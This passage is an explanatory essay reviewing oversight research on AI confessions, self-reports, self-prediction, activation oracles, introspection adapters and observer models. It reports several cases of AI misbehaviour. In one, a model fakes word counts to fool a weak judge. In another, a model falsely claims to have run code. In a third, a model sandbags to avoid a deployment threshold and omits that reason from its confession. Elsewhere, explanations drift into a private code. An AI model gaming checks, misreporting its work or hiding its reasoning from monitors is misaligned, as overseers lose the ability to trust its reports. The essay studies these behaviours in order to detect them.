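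All the hints were easy to describe and fairly similar to one another. Turpin and colleagues suspect the method might fail for complicated or unusual shortcuts, because the model would be unlikely to describe them in the first place.

### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions directly. After GPT-5 Thinking has answered a user, it receives a further message requesting a *confession*, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score has no effect on the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for its answer and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

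Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why honesty might earn a model more reward in its confession even when it doesn't in its answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. If the model denies the fake in its confession, it might again fool the judge half the time. But it could instead point to the exact line where it cheated, which is easy to do and check. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the fake earns more reward on average than denying it.

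OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. Users asked for letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all its failures.

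Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of answers on average. That is a percentage of all answers, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If it broke its instructions in 22% of answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess a fifth of its violations.

It isn't clear how much of this is an improvement in honesty. Even before the training, the model confessed fairly well when asked. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. They found that when the model had behaved badly, the main change was that it more often reported a definite failure instead of saying it was unsure. That could come from the model checking its work more thoroughly.

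Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, where the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an overseer who wants to know the model's grounds needs the reason it left out.

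Confessions also seem less useful for finding influences the model hasn't noticed. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had affected an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. According to OpenAI, almost all the unconfessed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The argument that honesty is easy assumes that the model knows what it did, so it doesn't apply to cases like that of a nurse who can't say which signs suggested an infection.

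### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report preferences that they had learned only from examples. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary buyers. One chose between flats, another between refrigerators, and so on. Each buyer had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher value of

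Σᵢ wᵢoᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and oᵢ is how much of that attribute the option has, on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices by each buyer but never saw the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how to compare the estimated and reported weights.

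| Attribute of the flat | Weight used | Weight reported | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 60 | 4,800 |
| Ceiling height | 40 | −20 | −800 |
| Natural light | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Quiet | −40 | −40 | 1,600 |
| Nearby shops | −80 | −40 | 3,200 |

Both sets of weights average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares:

r = 8,800/√(16,000 × 8,800) ≈ 0.74

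A perfect report would score 1 and an unrelated one about 0. This report is fairly good, but it gets the preference about ceilings backwards, so someone relying on it would predict the wrong choice between two flats that differed only in ceiling height.

In the real experiment, the correlation across the buyers was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Copies that had never seen the buyers' choices scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually like. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below 0.80, the highest the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights.

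This training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had implanted, such as which cereal they thought Jean Valjean would buy. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is harder to interpret, because the preferences came from the models' common sense, which could also produce a good guess about them.

The experiment shows that a model can learn something from examples alone and still put part of it into words. But the questions listed the five attributes, so the model only had to supply numbers. The nurses' task, too, would have been much easier if someone had given them a list of the relevant signs to rate.

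Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training the models to choose like a buyer might also have taught them to describe that buyer's preferences without drawing on the process that produced their choices.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

If a model has special access to its own workings, it should predict its own behavior better than an outsider with the same evidence can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether its next number in a sequence would be even. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

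Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more than about 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour made little further difference.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to such comparisons because differences in the two models' training and in what they learn easily could explain why one predicts itself better than the other predicts it. Testing the models in both directions rules out a simple difference in ability, but not these other differences.

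Binder and colleagues also ran an experiment without the second model. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on Claude's answers, without asking it anything about itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating facts it had memorised about itself.

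Even accurate predictions of this kind may reveal nothing about grounds. Suppose a model must predict the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". It could work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and report "u", without any access to why it would choose that word. Binder and colleagues suggest that models may predict themselves in this way, which would explain why they failed to make accurate predictions about long answers such as film reviews.

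Models also had no advantage in predicting their own behavior on the task most like the hint tests. Llama predicted whether it would give in to hints and to challenges such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

### Describing the computation itself

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, before producing an output. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about how they do this, and used existing interpretability methods to find the correct answers.

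- What does a feature respond to? A feature is a pattern in the activations. An automatic procedure runs the network on many texts and picks the description that best predicts where the feature is active. If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the description might be "city names".
- What would happen if part of the computation were different? The network completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes, perhaps to "Italy".
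- Would the answer change without the hint? The researchers remove the hint and run the model again.

The explaining model starts as either a copy of the model it describes or a different model. A judge scored each feature description out of 100 for how well it matched the reference description. The other scores are the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

| What the model had to explain | Copy of the same model | Different model | Without training |
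|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The copies did best, and training made a large difference. Before training, the model predicted in only 8.6% of the test cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half of them. Training on only 0.8% of the feature examples brought the copy to 71% to 89% of its final scores.

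Two close relatives of the Llama model explained its features about as well as its own copy did. A Llama model almost nine times as large did worse, although the gap narrowed after the researchers taught it to translate between the two networks' activations. Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than size. This is useful for debate because the debaters are often copies of the same model.

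The copy being trained also changes, while the model it describes stays fixed, so it learns to explain the model it was before training. Li and colleagues chose this setup because they wanted to explain existing models.

The work on features shows how much may remain unstated even when training succeeds. The model learns from descriptions of features that an automatic procedure writes. Li and colleagues tested how well these reference descriptions predicted the features' activity and found a correlation of only about 0.43. Errors in the labels and in the model that made the predictions explain some of the shortfall. But if a feature responds to a pattern that has no name, the procedure still has to describe the feature, and the model will learn to repeat that description.

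### Turning activations into text

Other researchers train a separate model, called an *activation oracle*, to take one model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles on about a million examples and then using them on altered versions of the original model without further training. An overseer might be able to use an oracle to ask about a model that won't report honestly on itself.

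Activation oracles' answers are not yet dependable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reviews earlier findings that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and that about half of their free-text answers in safety tests were too generic to check. Asking several times and keeping only the answers that agree reduces made-up answers, though an oracle could still make the same mistake every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether activations contain a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

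An *introspection adapter* is a small set of adjustments to a network's connections that makes the altered model itself report its behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers gave many copies of a model known behaviours, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only after receiving a password. They trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its behaviour, then tested it on copies not used in training. Someone had to describe each behaviour to train the adapter, so the method starts with behaviours that are easy to put into words. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses changes that nobody implanted on purpose.

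A *natural language autoencoder* learns to describe a language model's activations without being given correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text. Reinforcement learning rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the text must carry information about the activation. The researchers report that the explanations became more informative during training.

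But the second model may extract information that a human reader would miss or misunderstand. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small Qwen model. Training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking. When researchers replaced these with entirely implausible statements, the autoencoder eventually rebuilt the activations nearly as well as before, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The text had become something like a private code, so accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains the information, but not that its words mean what they appear to mean.

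### Looking inward or learning what to say?

The main objection to all this training is that a model may learn what correct explanations usually look like without drawing on its own computation. Claude may have learned its account of carrying the 1 this way. Training on better explanations might only improve a model's theory of how models behave.

Several of these experiments include partial answers. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights that common sense couldn't predict. Li and colleagues showed that a different model learned less from the same explanations. They also compared the trained copy with a method that found the most similar feature in the training data and reused its description. The method scored 58.5 and the copy scored 76.2, so the copy had learned to do more than look up the nearest example.

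*Introspective Coupling* (2026) adds another control by testing whether a model's explanations change as its behaviour changes. In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model to explain how hints affected its answers, using some explanations that were deliberately wrong. When at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, its own explanations matched that behaviour better than they matched the original model's. At 60% or below, they matched neither well. A model that only recited its training explanations should not have tracked its own changes this way. The tracking also did not require every training explanation to be correct.

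None of these controls shows how the model arrives at its report. For an overseer, that may matter less than whether the report remains accurate in cases nobody has measured. If a model correctly predicts that removing the professor's opinion would change its answer, the overseer can use the prediction, whatever produced it. A learned theory is more worrying when the new case doesn't resemble the training examples, which is also when an overseer most needs a report.

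Most of the tests cover one factor at a time. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* points out that identifying a weight or one piece of a computation is much easier than describing the whole sequence of steps behind an answer. A model that correctly reports that a hint mattered still hasn't explained how the hint changed its reasoning.

### Could a debater use these reports?

In debate, a false account can get as much reward as a true one if the judge believes it. But when researchers remove a hint and the model's answer changes, they can reward the model for reporting the hint's influence, or teach it to, even if a judge would have found another explanation more convincing. Confessions are closer to debate, because a judge scores them without necessarily knowing what the model did.

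Measuring what caused a debater's answers would help in cross-examination, which a debater can otherwise pass by consistently telling the same false story. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes close to testing this, though without a debate. Researchers added an *observer* to a Qwen model. The observer uses the same network as the assistant but has a separate role in the conversation, and it learns to answer questions about the assistant. The researchers train it on questions whose answers they can check. For example, they secretly tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to infer that instruction from the reply.

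In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly reported that the assistant hadn't run it. The table shows how well different methods detected such behaviour across five sets of tests, including flattery, lies under pressure and reward hacking. Scores are AUCs, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
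|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with equivalent training | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Assistant without extra training | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers treat the last row as evidence that sharing a network with the assistant helps. That row may exaggerate the benefit, because its two models did much worse than an outside model that had no such training. The observer's lead over the outside model, 0.907 to 0.828, seems a safer guide. But when the researchers let the observer reason before answering, it scored 0.823 and the outside model 0.822, so even that lead depended on how they asked. They also leave open whether the observer was introspecting or had only learned a good model of the assistant.

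These scores are for yes-or-no questions about what the assistant did. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the observer's longer explanations, so the results don't show that the observer could tell a judge why the assistant chose an answer.

Still, a debater could use an observer to decide what to test. Suppose Alice defends option C with a page of physics, and an observer attached to her saved copy reports that she would have chosen B without the professor's opinion. Bob can remove the opinion and run the copy again. If the answer changes, the judge has evidence about Alice's grounds without trusting the observer. This works only when the observer identifies something Bob can change.

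Using the reports to train the debaters would be riskier. If Alice lost whenever the observer contradicted her, training would favour any change to the shared network that prevented these contradictions. Such a change could make Alice more truthful or the observer less accurate. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* therefore recommends against using an observer's reports to train the assistant.
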